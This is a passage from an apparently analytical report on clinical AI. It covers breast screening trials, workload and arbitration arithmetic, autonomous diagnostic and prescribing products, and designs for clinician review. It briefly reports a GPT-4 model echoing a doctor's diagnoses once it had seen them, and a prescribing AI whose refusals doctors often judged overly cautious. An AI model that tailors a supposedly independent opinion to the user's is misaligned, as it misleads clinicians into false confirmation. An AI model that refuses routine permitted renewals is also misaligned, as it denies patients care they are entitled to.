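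In 2023 the researchers reported on the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, in groups of almost equal size. They recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings, which implies that nearly nine in ten women in that group had only one human reader. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the 2025 results: 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

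The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between a negative screening and the next one due. A screening method that misses more of the dangerous cancers should lead to more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported this outcome for 105,934 women. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (roughly 93).

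The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial narrowly met this criterion but didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

MASAI tested radiologists working with the AI in practice, so its results include any harm from over-reliance. However, it compared them only with radiologists working without AI. Because no group had the AI read alone, the trial can't show how much the remaining human reader contributed.

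### A normal tag and an alarm

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, and two people still read every mammogram. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software showed an alarm and marked the suspicious area only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. The radiologist could then accept or reject the suggestion.

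Eisemann and colleagues report adjusted rates of 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and 37.4 recalls per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. In the raw data, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without.

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the others, partly for its better zoom. This left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. Several other correction methods gave similar results. Still, more than half of the reported gain in cancers detected comes from the adjustment, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. I would put much less weight on PRAIM than on MASAI, despite PRAIM's size.

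The alarm appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues think screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alarms pointed to real cancers.

The normal tag could lead radiologists to miss cancers by making them less careful. Among mammograms that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The numbers of cancers are small, and the two groups had different mixes of readers, so the tag may not have caused the difference. If it did, radiologists in the AI group missed about 16 cancers they would otherwise have found, far fewer than the 204 they found after an alarm.

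### AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both human readers and use AI to look for cancers they missed. In GEMINI, the Scottish study described at the start of this report, 1,345 of the 10,889 women went to the review panel because the AI flagged them. The panel recalled 55 of these women, and 11 of them had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, and the AI added these 11, or about one per 1,000 women screened.

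*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that this extra step raised the reading workload by 6% and recalls by 11%. Most of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Arbitrators had already reviewed four of the 11 women in the ordinary way and decided not to recall them.

In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) used the same arrangement and also found additional cancers. A third reader could help because double reading misses some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from 2011 to 2016 showing that German screening, which uses double reading, detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers.

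This is the most cautious way to add AI, because no woman loses a human reading. But it makes a shortage of radiologists slightly worse. The GEMINI researchers estimated that the workload could fall by up to 31% if the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was clear. They based this estimate on a simulation, which they acknowledge can't fully capture how readers would change their behaviour.

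### How much reading does a replacement save?

If 100,000 women attend screening and two people read each woman's mammograms, they make 200,000 first readings. Replacing one of the two readers with AI reduces the number of human first readings to 100,000. But every disagreement between the AI and the remaining reader goes to arbitration, and arbitrating a case takes much longer than a first reading.

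Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes as much staff time as five readings. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, two human readers sent 3.9% of cases to arbitration, while one human and the AI sent 9.4%. For 100,000 women, the total workload with two human readers is

200,000 + 5 × 3,900 = 219,500 readings

and with one human and the AI it is

100,000 + 5 × 9,400 = 147,000 readings.

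The AI does half of the first readings, but the human reading workload falls by only 33%. The table shows how this reduction varies with how often the AI and the reader disagree.

| Share of cases going to arbitration with AI | Workload, in readings | Saving compared with two humans |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (no increase) | 119,500 | 46% |
| 9.4% | 147,000 | 33% |
| 15% | 175,000 | 20% |
| 23.9% | 219,500 | None |

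The AI also couldn't read 8.7% of the mammograms, for example because the woman had implants or there were more than the usual four images. Those women would still need two human readers, which lowers the saving in this example from 33% to about 30%.

Warren and colleagues report time savings of 36% at this centre and 44% at the other. They appear to have divided the time saved by the time spent on first readings alone. Including the original arbitration work, as the table does, gives 33% and 34%.

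Other studies of past mammograms suggest savings of a similar size. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that arbitration would rise from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases and that workload would fall by 30% to 45%, depending partly on how long arbitration takes. MASAI's 44% is a count of readings and doesn't measure radiologists' time.

A programme can reduce arbitration by setting the AI to flag fewer women, but the AI will then find fewer cancers. The right setting can also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system in the National Health Service (NHS), found that the threshold needed recalibrating when the system ran on live cases. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6% of women for recall, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. A software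 update to the mammography machines may explain the increase. Such an update could increase the arbitrators' workload even if the AI has not changed.

### Cancers that the arbitrators discard

Disagreements between the AI and the human reader take time to resolve, but they are the only way that replacing a reader can find extra cancers. If the AI flags a cancer that the human reader missed, the woman benefits only if the arbitrators accept the finding.

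Warren and colleagues tested this with mammograms from 45,602 women whose outcomes over the following 39 months were already known. Pairs of experienced readers, who could see the AI's marks, arbitrated the disputed cases. For 371 of the women, the original screening had found nothing, but they later had an interval cancer or a cancer found at their next screening. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

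| | Flagged by at least one reader | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 51 of 371 | 21 of 371 |
| One human reader and AI | 124 of 371 | 31 of 371 |

The AI more than doubled the number of these cancers that reached the arbitrators, but most of that gain was lost in arbitration. Overall, one human and the AI did about as well as two humans, with no clear increase in cancers found. So a hospital could save time this way without finding cancers any earlier.

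The arbitrators had a good catch rate for the AI's false alarms, overruling 2,307 of 3,124 (74%). But they also overruled the AI on 80 later cancers it had correctly recalled. The AI's sensitivity for later cancers was 27% to 29%, so it must have recalled about 105 of them, and the arbitrators rejected roughly three-quarters of those. They were therefore about as likely to reject a correct early warning as a false alarm. They did much better with cancers that the original screening had found, overruling the AI on only 13.

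The arbitrators often had good reason to reject these warnings. The location of the cancer was known in 84 of the 93 cases where arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who sees healthy tissue at the marked spot can reasonably dismiss the warning. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the AI didn't analyse. In GEMINI too, the panel's most common reason for not recalling a woman was that nothing notable had changed since her last mammogram. This is normally a sensible reason, but a slow-growing cancer may not change notably between mammograms.

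Studies that only simulate arbitration can't show how many of these cancers a programme would find. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, an Australian study of past mammograms, estimated that replacing a radiologist with AI would slightly reduce the number of cancers found. It also noted that the AI had detected interval cancers that the radiologists missed, so the result might improve if radiologists could see and act on its findings. The London study suggests that showing them the findings is not enough.

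### When the remaining reader leans on the AI

Replacing a reader also works less well if the remaining human stops looking for what the AI missed. Suppose the AI finds 75 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist reading independently would find 71% of the other 25. Together they would find about 93, assuming the arbitrators keep them all. In the Nottingham experiment described earlier, readers' detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39% when they saw the AI's output. At that lower rate, the pair would find about 85.

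Hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has decided should prevent most of this loss. ScreenTrustCAD did this. PRAIM hid its alarm until then but showed its normal tag from the start. In MASAI, radiologists could see a low score before clearing a woman, and usually no second person read the mammogram.

The radiologists who read alone in MASAI still had cancers to find. The Norwegian study tested two versions of MASAI's AI model on past mammograms. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, and scores of 1 to 9 to the other 13%. In MASAI, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms with these lower scores and would have had good reason to expect them to be normal.

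MASAI's results still make it unlikely that over-reliance did great harm overall. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI may have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers among the high-risk women to outweigh a few extra misses among the others. Testing this would require a trial that kept the same sorting rule but hid the score from half of the single readers.

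### Are the extra cancers harmless?

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to surgery or radiotherapy for no benefit. In-situ cancers are a particular concern. These are abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond where they began, usually a milk duct. Some would later become invasive, but doctors can't reliably tell which.

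PRAIM gives some grounds for worry. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 in-situ cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it, so more than half of the extra cancers were in situ. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. In the first MASAI results, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ.

The later MASAI results are more reassuring. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel reports that most of the extra cancers in the 2025 analysis were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it says suggests "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". Gommers and colleagues found that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 vs 89), fewer that were larger or more advanced (38 vs 48), and fewer outside the least aggressive subtype (43 vs 59). They presented these differences as descriptive, so any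 of them could be due to chance, but all point towards AI helping radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones.

I don't think this rules out overdiagnosis. In MASAI, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore wouldn't have been found before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, so AI brought their diagnosis forward by up to two years. Others might never have caused symptoms. The rise in sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these groups, because detecting a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity.

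If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, women who had AI-supported screening should have fewer cancers detected in their next round. If the number doesn't fall, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation.

### What screening programmes do now

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging*, a European Cancer Prevention Organization paper, says that European guidelines recommend double reading. The paper, which is separate from those guidelines, also says the MASAI results confirm a role for AI in the future of screening.

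In Germany, a binding national guideline requires two independent human readers, according to Eisemann and colleagues in 2025. Sites in the PRAIM study could use AI because it didn't replace either reader. The researchers want screening guidelines to include AI, and say someone still has to define when AI-supported reading could replace double reading.

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for breast screening every two years. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reported that some Swedish hospitals and clinics had introduced AI by 2024, and predicted that its use would grow dramatically. Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, uses AI routinely. The GEMINI researchers report that reading work there fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women. Those figures don't come from a randomised trial,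 so other changes in the programme may explain part of the improvement.

The UK still uses two human readers and is running a large trial before deciding whether to change. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. The trial will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

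ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes three groups. Each clinic day is assigned to one of them at random:

- Two people read each mammogram without AI.
- One person reads the mammogram first, and the AI then replaces the second reader.
- The AI reads first. One person reads the mammogram if the AI rates the risk as low, and two people do if it rates the risk as high. They know the AI's result, and cases with a very high score always go to arbitration.

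The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably refers to decisions on recall or to disputed cases, because in both AI groups a woman can be cleared when one reader and the AI agree, without a second person looking at her mammogram.

EDITH will test whether the advantages of AI hold in the UK, where women are screened every three years, and whether it matters if the reader sees the AI's result first. The second comparison won't isolate the effect of seeing the result first, because the two AI groups also differ in how many people read the high-risk mammograms. The researchers will count AI screening as a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and as acceptable on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000. They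 will also measure arbitration and how readers behave. Recruitment should end in November 2028, but the interval-cancer results will take longer because the researchers have to follow the women for at least three years or until their next screening.

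## Where may medical AI act without a clinician reviewing each case?

Regulators have allowed a few products to act without a clinician reviewing each case, or have set out how they could be allowed to. Each product does one narrow task and passes cases outside that task to a person.

| System | What it does alone | What a person handles | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (US) | Checks people with diabetes for eye disease | Follow-up of positive results | FDA authorisation, 2018 |
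| ChestLink (Europe) | Reports normal chest X-rays | Every other X-ray | CE mark, class IIb, 2022 |
| DERM (UK) | Clears harmless skin lesions | Suspicious lesions | CE mark, class III, 2025 |
| Doctronic (Utah) | Nothing in its first phase, but later renews prescriptions | Every renewal in the first phase | State waiver, signed October 2025 |

### An eye test that no specialist reads

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Regular screening prevents 95% of the resulting vision loss, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. But eye specialists are scarce, and many patients never get screened.

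LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, lets primary care clinics run the test. A trained staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and the software gives a result without a specialist looking at the pictures first. The result is either "refer to an eye care professional" or "rescreen in 12 months" (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

The FDA authorised the software in April 2018 through the De Novo route for new kinds of device. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) limits it to detecting "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, so it isn't a general eye examination.

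*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took wider, more detailed images and scans of each patient's eyes. Expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used these to determine who had the disease. The researchers set their targets in advance.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
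|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software could also read the images of 96.1% of participants. The sensitivity estimate met its target, but the interval shows that the true figure could be a few points lower.

About 24% of participants had the disease. Of 1,000 similar participants with readable images, the software would correctly refer about 208, miss 30, and refer 71 who didn't have the disease. About 4% of the people it cleared would have the disease, and most of them would learn of it only at a later screening.

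The trial measured the errors that patients would face, because no clinician changes the software's result before it reaches them. It didn't test whether the software saves anyone's sight. Updates are also easier to test when no clinician is involved. The maker ran a later version on the original trial's images and got almost the same accuracy (Innolitics, 2022). A new version of a supervised product might need to be tested with doctors again, since they may respond to it differently.

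The maker accepts liability for the software's results by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The review also cites the maker's figure that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. Other products have followed, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients.

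### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the report for a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. It leaves all other X-rays to radiologists. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health says it would prefer to call this "partial autonomy". ChestLink received a class IIb CE mark in March 2022, which allows its sale across Europe.

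A missed tumour could be fatal, so the ChestLink software clears an X-ray only when it estimates a very low chance of an abnormality. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, radiologists judged 429 X-rays normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of those, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. That is 28% of the normal X-rays but 7.8% of the total, so radiologists would still have had to read more than nine in ten.

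Oxipit (2022) reports a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays in which the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. At those rates, it would clear about a third of normal X-rays and two in every 1,000 abnormal ones. Oxipit says none of the missed findings was critical.

ChestLink starts reporting autonomously at a hospital only after an audit of the hospital's old images and a period in which radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check the reports, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*. The hospital then gets daily summaries of the cases the software reported. These make the software's decisions traceable, but they won't reveal a missed tumour unless someone looks at the X-ray again. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to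 Sectra's *Oxipit*.

### Harmless skin lesions

British GPs refer patients with suspicious moles and other lesions to an urgent cancer pathway, but most of these patients do not have cancer. DERM, an AI system made by Skin Analytics, analyses pictures that staff take with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. Hospitals can use it to discharge patients whose lesions it classes as harmless, while dermatologists see the rest.

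In 2025, DERM received a CE mark as a class III device, the EU's highest-risk class. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, then recommended using it for three years while researchers gather more evidence. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* describes the recommendation as conditional, although a company release reposted by Health Tech Digital (2025) calls it a formal endorsement of autonomous discharge.

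Skin Analytics says in *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* that DERM is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer. This figure is probably the share of cleared lesions that are harmless, which depends heavily on how common cancer is. If 5% of referred lesions were cancers, a hospital that discharged everyone would be right 95% of the time.

Sensitivity is more informative. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 poster whose authors all work for Skin Analytics, reports sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1% for different groups of cancers and precancerous lesions. Even these figures could be too high, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless. A cancer that DERM clears may therefore be found only if a second reader disagrees or the patient returns.

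NICE reports that DERM's manufacturer offers a discount to hospitals that share biopsy results, which gives them some reason to help with monitoring. These results can confirm the cancers DERM flagged, but they provide little information about patients who went home without a biopsy. For an extra £17, one of the company's dermatologists will give a case a second reading.

By June 2026, 24 NHS hospitals were using DERM, which had assessed more than 230,000 patients, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care*. Skin Analytics has since introduced a version for ordinary smartphones, intended for places such as pharmacies. Some people there would not have seen a GP first, so results from the cancer pathway may not apply to them.

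### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI make treatment decisions. Under a 12-month contract signed in October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce its licensing laws against the start-up Doctronic when its AI renews prescriptions. The service opened in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it covers only about 190 medicines.

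Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it had begun, asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), but the pilot is designed to remove that review.

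The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months of data, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor also reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's refusals were overly cautious.

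These figures measure how often the reviewers agreed with the AI, not how often it was right. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about. If they also tended to accept its recommendations, as doctors did in many of the experiments described earlier, this automation bias would raise the agreement rate and make the AI look readier to work alone. Planting a few unsafe renewals among the real ones, and stopping them before they reached a pharmacy, would show how often the reviewers catch unsafe renewals.

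The first phase is also too small to detect rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously harmful, a sample of 250 would have a 78% chance of including none. Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. For a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the second, well above Doctronic's 91%.

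The state has tightened some terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) called for removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and for extra checks on blood thinners. It also told Doctronic to delete a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but courts have not yet decided who is liable in such cases.

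About three months after launch, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside evaluation has since begun. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the experiment had grown to include Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on.

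### What the law still reserves for people

A CE mark allows a company to sell software, but it doesn't determine who must evaluate an X-ray. Under the EU's radiation-protection directive, 2013/59/Euratom, a health professional must take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure, including evaluating the result. A hospital could argue that a radiologist meets this duty by approving ChestLink's settings and auditing its reports, but national authorities could insist that a qualified person look at each image, which would rule out autonomous reporting. US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

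Photographs of skin and retinas involve no such radiation, so DERM and LumineticsCore avoid this obstacle.

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Some experts think the product needs FDA permission, but the company's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press (2026) whether they had sought it.

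The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Doctronic would therefore still need the FDA's agreement. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have proposed licensing AI medical services, many of them using a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI. The institute attributes much of the opposition to doctors' economic fears.

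### Should supervised software meet the same test?

Makers of autonomous diagnostic devices have to prove that the software is accurate on its own, while makers of supervised devices can rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors and rarely have to measure how often they do.

Suppose a supervised eye test misses 25% of diseased patients. If doctors find half of those, 12.5% go undetected, about the same as with LumineticsCore. If doctors find only a fifth, 20% go undetected, and patients would be better off with the autonomous product. A regulator can't tell which case applies without knowing both the software's miss rate and the doctors' catch rate.

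Stand-alone results would at least show what happens when a clinician accepts everything the software suggests, which is a good reason to require them from supervised products too. The pass mark needn't be the same, because a detector that marks many harmless spots would perform poorly on its own but could still help a radiologist who dismisses the false marks quickly.

Stand-alone testing works less well for rare conditions. If a disease appears on one X-ray in 10,000, the Finnish study would have included about one case. This matters little for a product that detects a single common disease, but ChestLink has to rule out every important abnormality before it labels an X-ray normal. An experienced radiologist may recognise that something is wrong without having seen the condition before. The problem remains when a radiologist supervises the software, since the radiologist may look less carefully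 at an X-ray already labelled normal.

A test can also leave out facts that a clinician would have known. Doctronic's software may not see recent blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a pregnancy recorded elsewhere. Utah's AI office acknowledges this gap but chose to encourage, not require, access to patients' full records, partly because doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without them. It also argued that the list of medicines already excluded those needing routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to accept, because the list included furosemide and spironolactone, which can upset the body's salt balance and are normally monitored with blood tests. A fairer test would compare the AI's decisions with those of doctors who had the complete record.

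Some patients will want a human however accurate the software is, perhaps because its questions don't cover what worries them. Utah's contract lets them ask for a physician at any point. But by one estimate the office cites, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment.

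## What makes clinician review work better?

Makers and hospitals can change how clinicians work with an AI system without changing the system itself. They can change when clinicians see its answer, make them slow down, send them fewer cases, train them or give them more time.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording provisional answers. The table covers the findings on which experts were most likely to agree.

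| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 62% | 66% |
| Wrongful override rate | 4% | 6% |

Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first reduces total errors only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6%. The radiologists who answered first changed only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Answering first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

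A larger experiment outside medicine found a clearer benefit from making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers classroom problems with AI recommendations, half of them misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first had about 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct answer compared with those who didn't. They did slightly worse when the advice was good, but that difference could have been due to chance.

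The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions can also affect a language model's answer. In the trial of a customised GPT-4 by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctors went first. The AI was meant to list its diagnoses independently. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it went first, but 48% of the time when it had already received the doctor's answer. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Software can avoid the problem by locking the model's answer before sending it the doctor's.

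### Forcing a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out", that interrupts quick, automatic thinking during a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about a quarter of the time. Before seeing its suggestion, some participants had to click a button, some had to give their own answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds.

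When the AI misidentified the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion and explanation from the start followed it 64% of the time. The forcing designs reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. But people without AI got 49% right on the same questions. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so forcing probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right about as much as it raised accuracy when the AI was wrong. None of the three designs clearly outperformed the others.

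Participants tended to give worse ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. A hospital that chooses software by how much its doctors like it could therefore end up with weaker review. Pauses also add up, since waiting 30 seconds for each of 40 draft messages would take a doctor 20 minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can reduce performance. Pauses are probably best saved for decisions that could cause serious harm.

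### Dividing cases between the AI and the clinician

Software can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. This may be worth trying, because radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when they saw middling probabilities. Withholding those would remove some of the most harmful advice, but doctors might then assume that any advice they do see is right.

CoDoC, a method developed at Google, instead decides whether the AI or a clinician should judge each case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a rule that works roughly as follows:

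1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the AI's confidence score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say a few hundred cases are typically enough.
2. Choose the score at which the AI calls a case positive, and a weight λ for sensitivity relative to specificity.
3. For each score, estimate how much accuracy would change if a clinician decided instead.
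4. Send a new case to the clinician if the estimated change is positive. Otherwise, accept the AI's answer.

Below the cut-off, the AI calls the patient healthy. A clinician can improve on that only by finding disease the AI missed, and can make it worse only by raising a false alarm. The advantage of using the clinician at score *z* is therefore

λ × *D*(*z*) − (1 − λ) × *H*(*z*)

*D*(*z*) is the share of all diseased patients who have score *z* and are flagged by the clinician, and *H*(*z*) is the corresponding share of all healthy patients. Above the cut-off, the clinician can gain by clearing healthy patients and lose by dismissing diseased ones.

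Suppose λ is 0.5, and in one band of scores below the cut-off the clinician flags 3% of all diseased patients and 1% of all healthy ones. The advantage is 0.5 × 3% − 0.5 × 1%, or one percentage point, so these cases go to the clinician. In a lower band, the clinician flags 0.2% of all diseased patients and 2% of all healthy ones, which makes the advantage negative, so the AI decides these cases. The AI typically decides cases with very low or very high scores, and the clinician decides those in between.

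On past British mammograms, using CoDoC with double reading would have reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and found as many cancers. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial tuberculosis products. The other two were much more accurate than the radiologists, and Dvijotham and colleagues showed that even a rule fitted to the test answers would hardly have improved them.

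All of these results come from historical data. The clinicians read an ordinary mix of cases and might behave differently if they received only the difficult ones. Nobody would review the AI's confident answers, so no clinician would catch its confident mistakes. A product used this way needs the same evidence as an autonomous device for the cases it decides without review.

### Training and time

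Teaching doctors about automation bias is cheap but probably not enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that steps that make doctors think a case through improve diagnosis more than education about bias does. The AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still did worse when given flawed advice, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Training on a product's actual mistakes, with feedback, is more likely than a general warning to teach doctors which advice to doubt, though they would need retraining after major updates.

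The evidence for protected review time is mostly indirect. The intensive care doctors who stopped most unsafe doses were under no time pressure, but the doses were also meant to be recognisable as unsafe. Some software encourages speed. Eisemann and colleagues report that the viewer in the German screening study had a tab that showed only mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, one after another, for faster reading. Any cancer the AI had wrongly tagged as normal would be in that list.

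Checking AI output uses up some of the time savings that make AI attractive. Suppose software cuts the time for a scan from five minutes to four, so a radiologist could read 15 an hour instead of 12. If the hospital schedules all 15, she has no extra time for scans where she disagrees with the software. Scheduling 14 would leave her four minutes an hour for those scans.

### Do clinicians lose the skill to disagree?

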